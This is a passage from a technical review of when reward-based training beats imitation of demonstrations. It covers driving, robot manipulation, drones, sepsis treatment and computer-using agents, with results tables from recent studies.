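Ordinary DAgger raised the driving score but not the success rate. The full method raised the success rate by 6.2 points, or about 14 routes. Its teacher drove worse than PDM-Lite, with 82% success against 92%, partly because it ignored hidden road users. The full method's teacher was still the better teacher because its plans worked in the states where the policy needed help and depended on things the policy could see.

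The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar situations. On Fail2Drive, a benchmark with new objects and layouts, success rose from 55% to 66% in the changed scenarios, but only from 79.3% to 80.0% in their ordinary counterparts. The policy never trained on a reward, though a developer who saw the same pattern after reinforcement learning might well credit the reward.

However, the teacher's collision check is similar to a reward, because it gives a simple pass-or-fail score to outcomes that no driver has demonstrated. RoG-DAgger uses that score to choose a demonstration, and the policy then learns by ordinary imitation. The check is limited because it assumes that other road users won't react and covers only a short list of plans.

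### Rare recordings with missing camera views

Demonstrations of a rare event may already exist in a form that a policy can't use. Dashboard cameras record many strange events, but they film only the view ahead, and many driving policies also need side views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's path from the front video and then generates matching video for the other cameras. The event and the driver's response still come from the real recording.

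They used the results for supervised fine-tuning of Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it in closed loop on rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles. The simulator's overall score runs from 0 to 1 in the table:

| Added training data | Collision rate | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 random clips | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Random clips and rare events, all views real | 0% | 0.764 |
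| Random clips and rare events, side views synthetic | 0% | 0.748 |
| The same, plus Waymo events with synthetic side views | 5.6% | 0.748 |

Synthetic side views worked almost as well as real ones, which is the paper's main result. However, the random clips alone removed about four-fifths of the collisions, possibly because the original model was poorly adapted to the cameras or the simulator and a few thousand ordinary examples fixed that. Comparing only the first and fourth rows would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the rare data.

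The remaining improvement, from 11.1% to zero, may come from very few events. Liu and colleagues ran 53 events twice each, but the averages of 11.1%, 5.6% and 0% match two, one and zero cases out of 18.

Adding Waymo's rare events improved the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in content, so the benefit of adding rare data depends on which events it contains. The NVIDIA data contained 62 cases in which a worker or police officer directed traffic, and the Waymo data contained none. The NVIDIA data also had 671 cases with temporary routes or weak markings, compared with 52 in the Waymo data.

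### Takeovers as demonstrations and as practice scenes

TakeVLA uses the same interventions for both kinds of training, which allows a rough comparison. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in CARLA with PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, ready to take over. Takeovers usually come from people, but here PDM-Lite made all of them. It stepped in when SimLingo failed to slow down behind another vehicle, when a collision was less than a second away at constant speed, or when the car got stuck.

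PDM-Lite then drove for 2.5 seconds, giving the policy a demonstration. The second before the takeover has no expert action to copy, so Gao and colleagues labeled it with a written warning, such as an instruction to avoid a collision by stopping. SimLingo describes its decision in words before it plans a path, so training on the warning can change how it drives.

After supervised fine-tuning on this material, the policy practised with a reward in two-second simulations of the same scenes. The reward subtracts the distance from the expert's path at each step, and a further 30 points for a collision. The results after one round were:

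| Training so far | Driving score | Success | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Plus takeover demonstrations | 86.2 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| Plus clearer wording of the reasons | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Plus warnings before the takeover | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Plus practice with a reward | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

Supervised training produced 3.5 points of the 4.0-point gain in success rate, and the reward added about half a point, or one route in 220. That half point could easily be noise, since reported results for a single model, SimLingo, differ by 2.5 points on this benchmark. Zhong and colleagues list its success rate as 67.3%, while Gao and colleagues got 64.8% when they reproduced it.

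The reward was at a disadvantage because it was applied after training on demonstrations and could fix only the errors that remained. Gao and colleagues did not test it without the supervised stages. The reward also relies partly on demonstrations, since one of its two terms measures closeness to a demonstration. When they removed the other term, which concerns collisions, success stayed the same but the average time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds, below its level before the reward stage. The collision term therefore seems to have helped mainly with keeping a safe distance.

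After three rounds of takeovers and training, TakeVLA succeeded on 73.7% of routes. RoG-DAgger, which gave the policy no reward, reached 73.5%. The two projects used different language models and training data, so we can't tell from these results which signal is better. They do show that, on this benchmark, training on well-made demonstrations can match a method that includes a reward stage.

### When made-to-order demonstrations can replace a reward

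The trade-off takes the number of demonstrations as given, but a developer with a simulator and a good teacher can make more. Suppose a scenario occurs once in 100 million stretches of driving. A million random recordings would contain 0.01 examples of it on average. If a teacher supplies ten varied demonstrations, the policy has as many examples as those recordings would contain, on average, of a scenario a thousand times as common. In the earlier simple model, one example was enough for imitation, so a reward-trained policy that fails 5% of the time would then have no advantage.

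The substitution works only if the teacher can produce a good response in the states that the policy reaches. PDM-Lite often could not, and in Dagdanov and colleagues' blocked-lane scenes the autopilot failed every time. The policy must also receive the information that the teacher reacts to, and someone has to find or build the scenario. A reward doesn't remove that last requirement, since World Engine can discover only failures that its recordings contain.

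If these conditions hold and a short simulation can identify a good plan, there may be little reason to prefer reinforcement learning, because the developer can search for the plan once and train the policy to copy it. A reward is more useful when the right action depends on a longer exchange with other drivers. In a dense merge, for example, whether a gap opens may depend on how the car approaches it. A teacher that assumes other drivers won't react can reject a merge that would have worked, while a policy that practises among reactive vehicles can discover it.

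Demonstrations are better than rewards for teaching conventions such as making way for an ambulance. Such conventions are hard to write into a reward, but a competent driver could demonstrate pulling over in the simulator.

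## Robots, aircraft and other learned controllers

Nothing in the argument for the trade-off is specific to cars, and Li and colleagues suggest that World Engine's method could extend to other machines. For the reasoning to carry over, though, a domain has to meet four conditions:

- Demonstrations are cheap for common cases. If they are expensive everywhere, a reward may help with ordinary cases as much as with rare ones.
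- Someone can score failures, including failures that no demonstration contains.
- The policy has a safe place to practise. Without one, it has only the reward labels on recorded actions.
- Practice can start in the rare case. Otherwise the policy meets that case in training as seldom as in normal operation.

| Domain | Cheap demonstrations | Failures that can be scored | Safe practice | A start in the rare case |
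|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes, from fleets | Collisions, but hardly conventions | In simulators | If someone has recorded or foreseen it |
| Robot manipulation | No | Usually, because most tasks have a clear goal | In simulators, mainly with rigid objects | Yes, for new positions and objects |
| Small drones | No, they need skilled pilots | Crashes are easy to detect | In simulators, and sometimes in real flight | Yes |
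| Treating sepsis | Yes, from hospital records | Survival, but only long after the decision | No | No |
| Computer use | Fairly | Often, from the final screen | In emulators and copies of websites | If someone can build the task |

### How much robot imitation loses with few demonstrations

Robot manipulation provides the most direct evidence, because researchers can vary the number of demonstrations while keeping the tasks the same. Many recent experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers first train them on large collections of robot data and then fine-tune them on demonstrations of the target task. Collecting these demonstrations takes a lot of work, because a person often has to steer the robot through each one. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and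 Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), five hours of demonstrations can be enough for a simple task, but complex two-armed tasks need more than 100 hours.

Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, measured how imitation alone depends on the number of demonstrations. They fine-tuned six models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its Spatial suite has ten short tasks that differ in where the objects are. With all 432 demonstrations, five of the six models succeeded in 97–99% of attempts. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, success ranged from 31% to 94%:

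| Model | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 94% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% |
| π0 | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% |

The drop was larger on the Long suite, where each task has several steps in sequence. π0 succeeded 14.5% of the time with 50 demonstrations, 49.8% with 100 and 85% with all 379. This strongly supports premise 2, that imitation gets worse in scenarios with few demonstrations. It is also cleaner evidence than the driving results, because a smaller driving dataset usually has a different mix of scenes as well.

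The table also shows why the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of coverage. π0 and π0.5 have the same architecture and differ mainly in their earlier training, but π0.5 matched π0 with two to five times fewer demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task, a reward could add at most 6 percentage points to π0.5 but 69 to GR00T N1.6. A stronger general model isn't always quicker to adapt. GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 reportedly outperform N1.5 without fine-tuning, but they needed more demonstrations on the three suites with short tasks.

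### Adding a reward for success

In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) follow imitation with training on a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Their method, RIPT-VLA, has the policy make several attempts from the same starting position and compares each result with the average of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each failure scores 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

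In their experiments with few demonstrations, Tan and colleagues used QueST, a small model with 20 million parameters. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) applies a similar method to OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the two on LIBERO and adds the SimpleVLA-RL results on five two-armed tasks from another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0:

| Test and model | Demonstrations per task | Imitation | With reward | Gain in points | Failures removed |
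|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four suites, OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% | 48.0 | 94% |
| LIBERO, four suites, OpenVLA-OFT | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 8.1 | 90% |
| LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | 17.3% | 91.7% | 74.4 | 90% |
| LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA-OFT | 50 | 86.5% | 98.5% | 12.0 | 89% |
| LIBERO-Long, QueST | 5 | 50.2% | 71.4% | 21.2 | 43% |
| LIBERO-Long, QueST | 50 | 68.8% | 87.5% | 18.7 | 60% |
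| RoboTwin 2.0, OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% | 18.1 | 20% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, OpenVLA-OFT | 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% | 22.2 | 31% |

The first four rows fit the trade-off very well in absolute terms. With one demonstration per task, the reward added about six times as many points as with 50, and the result was better than imitation of the full dataset. But the reward removed almost the same share of failures in both cases. The gain in points was larger with one demonstration mostly because imitation had left far more failures to remove.

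For QueST, the gain from the reward varied little with the number of demonstrations. The reward added 20.8 percentage points with one demonstration per task, 21.2 with five and 18.7 with 50, and it removed a larger share of the failures with 50 than with five. On RoboTwin, the reward both added more points and removed a larger share of the failures with the larger number of demonstrations. Premise 4, that the reward's marginal value rises as examples become scarcer, therefore holds clearly in only one of these three comparisons, and only when the gain is measured in percentage points.

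Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one. With a single demonstration per task on LIBERO-Long, the reward added 74.4 points in one study and 20.8 in the other, but the models differed greatly in size and earlier training. Even the same model can start from different scores. With all the demonstrations, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in *SimpleVLA-RL*, which used a single camera view, started from 91.0%. Tan and colleagues' version started from 96.7%, so the reward could add at most 3.3 points, and it added 0.8.

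RIPT-VLA's best-known result, an increase in success from about 4% to 97% with one demonstration, comes from a single pair of tasks. The model, QueST, had already learned from 50 demonstrations of the same task in a different scene, so it had to transfer a skill it largely had. When the objects stayed the same but the goal changed, the reward raised average success from 0.7% to 59.7% with three demonstrations and from 29.4% to 79.7% with ten. The gain was larger with three demonstrations, but the reward again removed a smaller share of the failures than it did with ten.

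Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, developed a version of this training for π0 and π0.5, which generate actions much as a diffusion policy does. They first fine-tuned π0 on 58 demonstrations for three LIBERO suites and 208 for the Long suite, after which it succeeded 57.6% of the time on average. Practice with a success reward raised this to 97.6%, compared with 94.2% for imitation of the full dataset. They did not train the full-dataset model further with a reward, so this experiment doesn't show how the gain depends on the number of demonstrations.

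### Large gains with many demonstrations

A reward can also help a great deal when there are many demonstrations. On ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on 16,384 demonstrations, and the reward still added 39 to 51 points. The benchmark combines 16 objects, 17 receptacles and 16 tables into 4,352 tasks, so each combination had fewer than four demonstrations on average. That may explain part of the gain, although the policy could also generalise across combinations.

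On CALVIN, where the robot has to complete five tasks in a row, π0 and π0.5 learned from the same collection of over 20,000 demonstrations. Training with the reward then raised π0's score from 57.5% to at most 61.7%, and π0.5's from 61.3% to 87.0%. The number of demonstrations can't explain this difference.

*Z-1* (2026), from the Zioneer Robot Team, provides a similar comparison across tasks. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,199 demonstrations of 24 simulated household tasks, an average of 50 per task. Practice with a reward then raised average success from 67.4% to 80.6%, with very different gains by type of task:

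| Type of task | Imitation | With reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink and tap | 63.2% | 94.3% | 31.1 |
| Pick and place | 53.9% | 70.9% | 17.0 |
| Drawers | 83.4% | 96.1% | 12.7 |
| Doors | 93.2% | 97.0% | 3.8 |

The gains were large for turning on a tap, where the robot has to make precise contact after an easy approach. This resembles the critical states that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which few actions work. For some tasks, the team had all the attempts in a group share the same approach and branch off near the object, so differences in reward depended mostly on the difficult part. But the team chose the training techniques separately for each task, so the gains don't measure the effect of difficulty alone.

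### Practice in simulation, work on a real robot

In the experiments so far, the robot practised and took its test in the same simulator. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested real robot arms after practice in simulation. For each of four tabletop tasks, they collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations and used them to generate 1,000 simulated ones. After imitating both sets, the policy practised in the simulator with a reward while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. BC-SAC combines its signals in the same way, but here the imitation term has the extra job of keeping the policy suited to real camera images and real movements. The average success rates on the real robot were:

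| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus practice with a reward | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The second and third rows are the ones to compare because both policies had the same demonstrations. The reward stage added 24 and 20 points, but it also added closed-loop practice, so these numbers alone don't show how much of the gain came from the reward. On a drawer-opening task, Shi and colleagues also tried imitating attempts generated by a strong reward-trained policy, and report that practising directly was still better.

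They then varied the number of real drawer demonstrations up to 200. The imitation methods improved with more data, but still did worse than, or only about as well as, a reward-trained policy that had far fewer demonstrations. This is good evidence that a reward can replace some real demonstrations of a difficult task. Exactly how many it can replace is uncertain, because the study used one training run per condition and only 20 real attempts per test of the drawer task.

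Real demonstrations were still essential. When Shi and colleagues removed them from both stages on a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded only 6.3% of the time on the real robot, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Practising in a simulator can be safe, but the simulator can be too unlike the real world to replace demonstrations.

### The lower limit on demonstrations

A policy that never succeeds learns nothing from a success-or-failure reward. *SimpleVLA-RL* shows this on RoboTwin. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0% of attempts both before and after practice with the reward. Practice raised its success rate by 18.1 percentage points when it had 100 demonstrations and by 22.2 when it had 1,000.

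The reason is easy to calculate. If the policy succeeds with probability q and makes K independent attempts from one starting position, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − qᴷ − (1 − q)ᴷ

If all the attempts have the same result, each one equals the average of the others and the policy learns nothing from the group. For groups of eight, the size used in SimpleVLA-RL, the results are:

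| Success rate q | Groups with both results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, the policy needs about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one useful comparison. A fast simulator can run that many attempts, so a low success rate slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. Useful comparisons also become scarce near 100%, but by then the policy has little left to learn.

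Practice tends to help more on tasks where the policy starts with a higher success rate, because it has more successes to learn from, though the starting rate isn't the only influence. With 100 demonstrations, the policy picked up two bottles in 1.2% of attempts, and practice raised this only to 4.3%. On moving a can next to a pot, it improved from 9.4% to 51.6%. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), which also trains OpenVLA-OFT with a success reward, a policy improved from about 10% to 96% on a hammering task.

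Chen and colleagues report that they needed at least 40 demonstrations in total, about one for each of the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites, to get some successes on every task. With those 40 demonstrations, π0.5 started at a 77.1% success rate and reached 98.3% after practice. The minimum was much higher on RoboTwin, where 100 demonstrations per task still left one of the five tasks with a success rate close to zero. The number needed depends on the task and on what the model already knows.

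The reward's value can therefore rise as demonstrations become scarce and then fall again when they are almost absent. In the earlier simple model, it rises and falls in the same way when practice can start only from recordings, because without them the policy has nowhere to start. Here, the value falls because the policy never finishes the task and so learns nothing, even though it can start any number of times.

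Developers can sometimes get round this limit by making success easier to reach. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned efficiently after imitating the 1,000 simulated demonstrations, but made almost no progress without them, even after three million steps of practice. Developers can also reward partial progress, as on ManiSkill, where the robot earned 0.1 for gripping an object and 1 for placing it correctly. Or they can start the agent close to the goal, as Salimans and Chen did in Montezuma's Revenge.

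The limit probably matters less for collisions in driving. A policy that has learned ordinary driving will avoid a crash in at least some attempts at an unfamiliar cut-in, so its practice produces both good and bad results. Driving conventions are harder to learn from reward. If a policy never pulls over for an ambulance, even a perfect reward cannot reinforce that behavior, and one demonstration could make a large difference.

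### A new task and a rare event within a task

Most of these robot experiments reduce the number of demonstrations of a whole task, whereas a rare scenario occurs occasionally within a task that has plenty of demonstrations. A robot with one demonstration of opening a drawer can practise opening drawers in every attempt. But if a drawer jams once in 100,000 openings, the robot will almost never practise with a jammed one unless a developer builds that case into the simulator. The curse of rarity therefore hardly affects the LIBERO results, and they don't show how well a robot trained with a reward would handle the jammed drawer.

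Tests in unfamiliar conditions come closer. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared imitation and reward training for OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Both versions trained only in familiar conditions:

| Test conditions | Imitation | Reward training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 82% | 92% | 10 |
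| Unfamiliar, average | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Changes to what the robot sees | 74% | 76% | 2 |
| Changes to language | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Changes to the required actions | 46% | 82% | 36 |

The gain was largest where the robot had to move differently and almost zero where the scene only looked different. This fits the earlier distinction between a car in an unfamiliar position and an oddly painted truck. During practice the robot makes mistakes and ends up in many positions that no demonstration covers, but in familiar scenes it sees no new textures.

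However, on a similar test, Chen and colleagues found that the reward helped more in familiar conditions, raising the success rate of π0.5 by 50.8 points there and by 22.9 in unfamiliar ones. In both studies, the reward removed a larger share of the failures in familiar conditions. Neither policy practised in the unfamiliar conditions, so the results measure how well learning carries over to them, not how much a reward would help if practice started there.

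The evidence on new tasks is also mixed. *SimpleVLA-RL* trained policies on nine tasks and tested them on one unseen task at a time. As the policies improved on the training tasks, reward training also improved performance on the unseen ones, while further imitation often reduced it, sometimes to zero. On another benchmark, with 45 training tasks and five unseen ones, Chen and colleagues found no consistent improvement. A developer can't assume that practice on common tasks will prepare a robot for rare ones.

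A success reward also does not specify how the robot should succeed. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, every demonstration of moving a can showed the robot grasping, lifting and placing it, but the robot learned through practice to push the can instead. Pushing is efficient if only the final position matters. If the can were open and full, the reward would also have to penalise spills.

Poyarkov and colleagues also tested how imitation affects the amount of practice a robot needs. They added a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, kept it constant for 100,000 steps and reduced it to zero by step 300,000. With the penalty, the robot performed about as well after one million steps as it did after two million with reward training alone. Performance in unfamiliar conditions didn't suffer, possibly because the penalty reached zero well before training ended.

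### Drones

Small drones are unusual because real crashes can cost little. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) let a drone fly into objects 11,500 times in indoor spaces. They labelled camera images from the start of each flight as safe and images from just before the crash as unsafe, then trained a network to tell them apart. The drone used the network's predictions to choose between flying straight ahead and turning, without needing a pilot to demonstrate how to avoid obstacles.

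The experiment is an early example of learning from outcomes that experts avoid, although it used ordinary supervised classification instead of reinforcement learning. It was also set up to produce failures, with a crash on every flight.

More recent work on agile flight relies on simulators. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a racing drone called Swift without pilot demonstrations. Its reward favoured progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and penalised crashes. The researchers used measurements from real flights to correct the simulator. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

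Drone racing is a narrow task with a clear goal and an accurate simulator, so a reward can be enough even for common situations, not just for those with few recordings. But Swift had not practised recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots can sometimes carry on if the drone still works. Swift had a good reward and a good simulator, but it didn't learn to handle this rare case because its practice never started from a crash.

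Demonstrations become useful again when a drone has to fly from camera images. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight*, Xing, Romero and colleagues (2024) first trained a teacher policy with a reward and exact information about the drone's state. A second policy learned to imitate the teacher from images, then improved by practising with a reward. This worked in cases where learning from images by reward alone failed. The demonstrations came from the teacher, so the researchers could make as many as they needed.

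### Medical treatment

Hospitals have many records of what doctors do, but a policy can't safely practise on patients. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a policy on past records. It chose doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived.

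They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, which gives 18,750 state-action pairs. For safety, the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors had chosen reasonably often in a given state. This restriction is sensible, but it means the reward can't fill a gap in the demonstrations. If doctors have treated a rare condition in only one way, the records contain no evidence about the alternatives. Premise 3, that a reward still gives usable guidance where demonstrations are scarce, is therefore weakest here.

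In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations. This doesn't establish that the policy would save lives, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are already more likely to die. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, also warn that the number of patients whose records are useful for testing a new policy can be much smaller than the total. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only one in 1,024 patients with ten decisions would have received the recommended treatment throughout. That is about 17 out of 17,000 such patients, and there might be none with a given rare condition.

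### Computer-using agents

Agents that operate phones and websites can practise safely in an emulator or a copy of a site that can be reset. In *DigiRL*, an early experiment, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way to control an Android phone from screenshots. The model completed 17.7% of the test tasks after supervised training on human demonstrations, and 67.2% after further training with reinforcement learning. A separate vision-language model judged from the screen whether each attempt had succeeded.

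The gain is large even though the tasks were ordinary ones, such as searching for information or finding a product in an online shop. As with lane keeping in driving, demonstrations of common tasks could not show the agent how to recover from its own mistakes or handle pages that had changed since the recording.

Developers can also create practice tasks instead of waiting for users to bring them. *WebRL* (2024), by Qi, Liu and colleagues, generates new web tasks from the ones an agent has failed. This makes difficult cases more frequent in training, but because it starts from past failures, it may not reach a rare case that nobody has thought to include. Judging success by the final screen can also be misleading, because an agent that books the right flight but accidentally cancels another booking may still end on a normal confirmation page.
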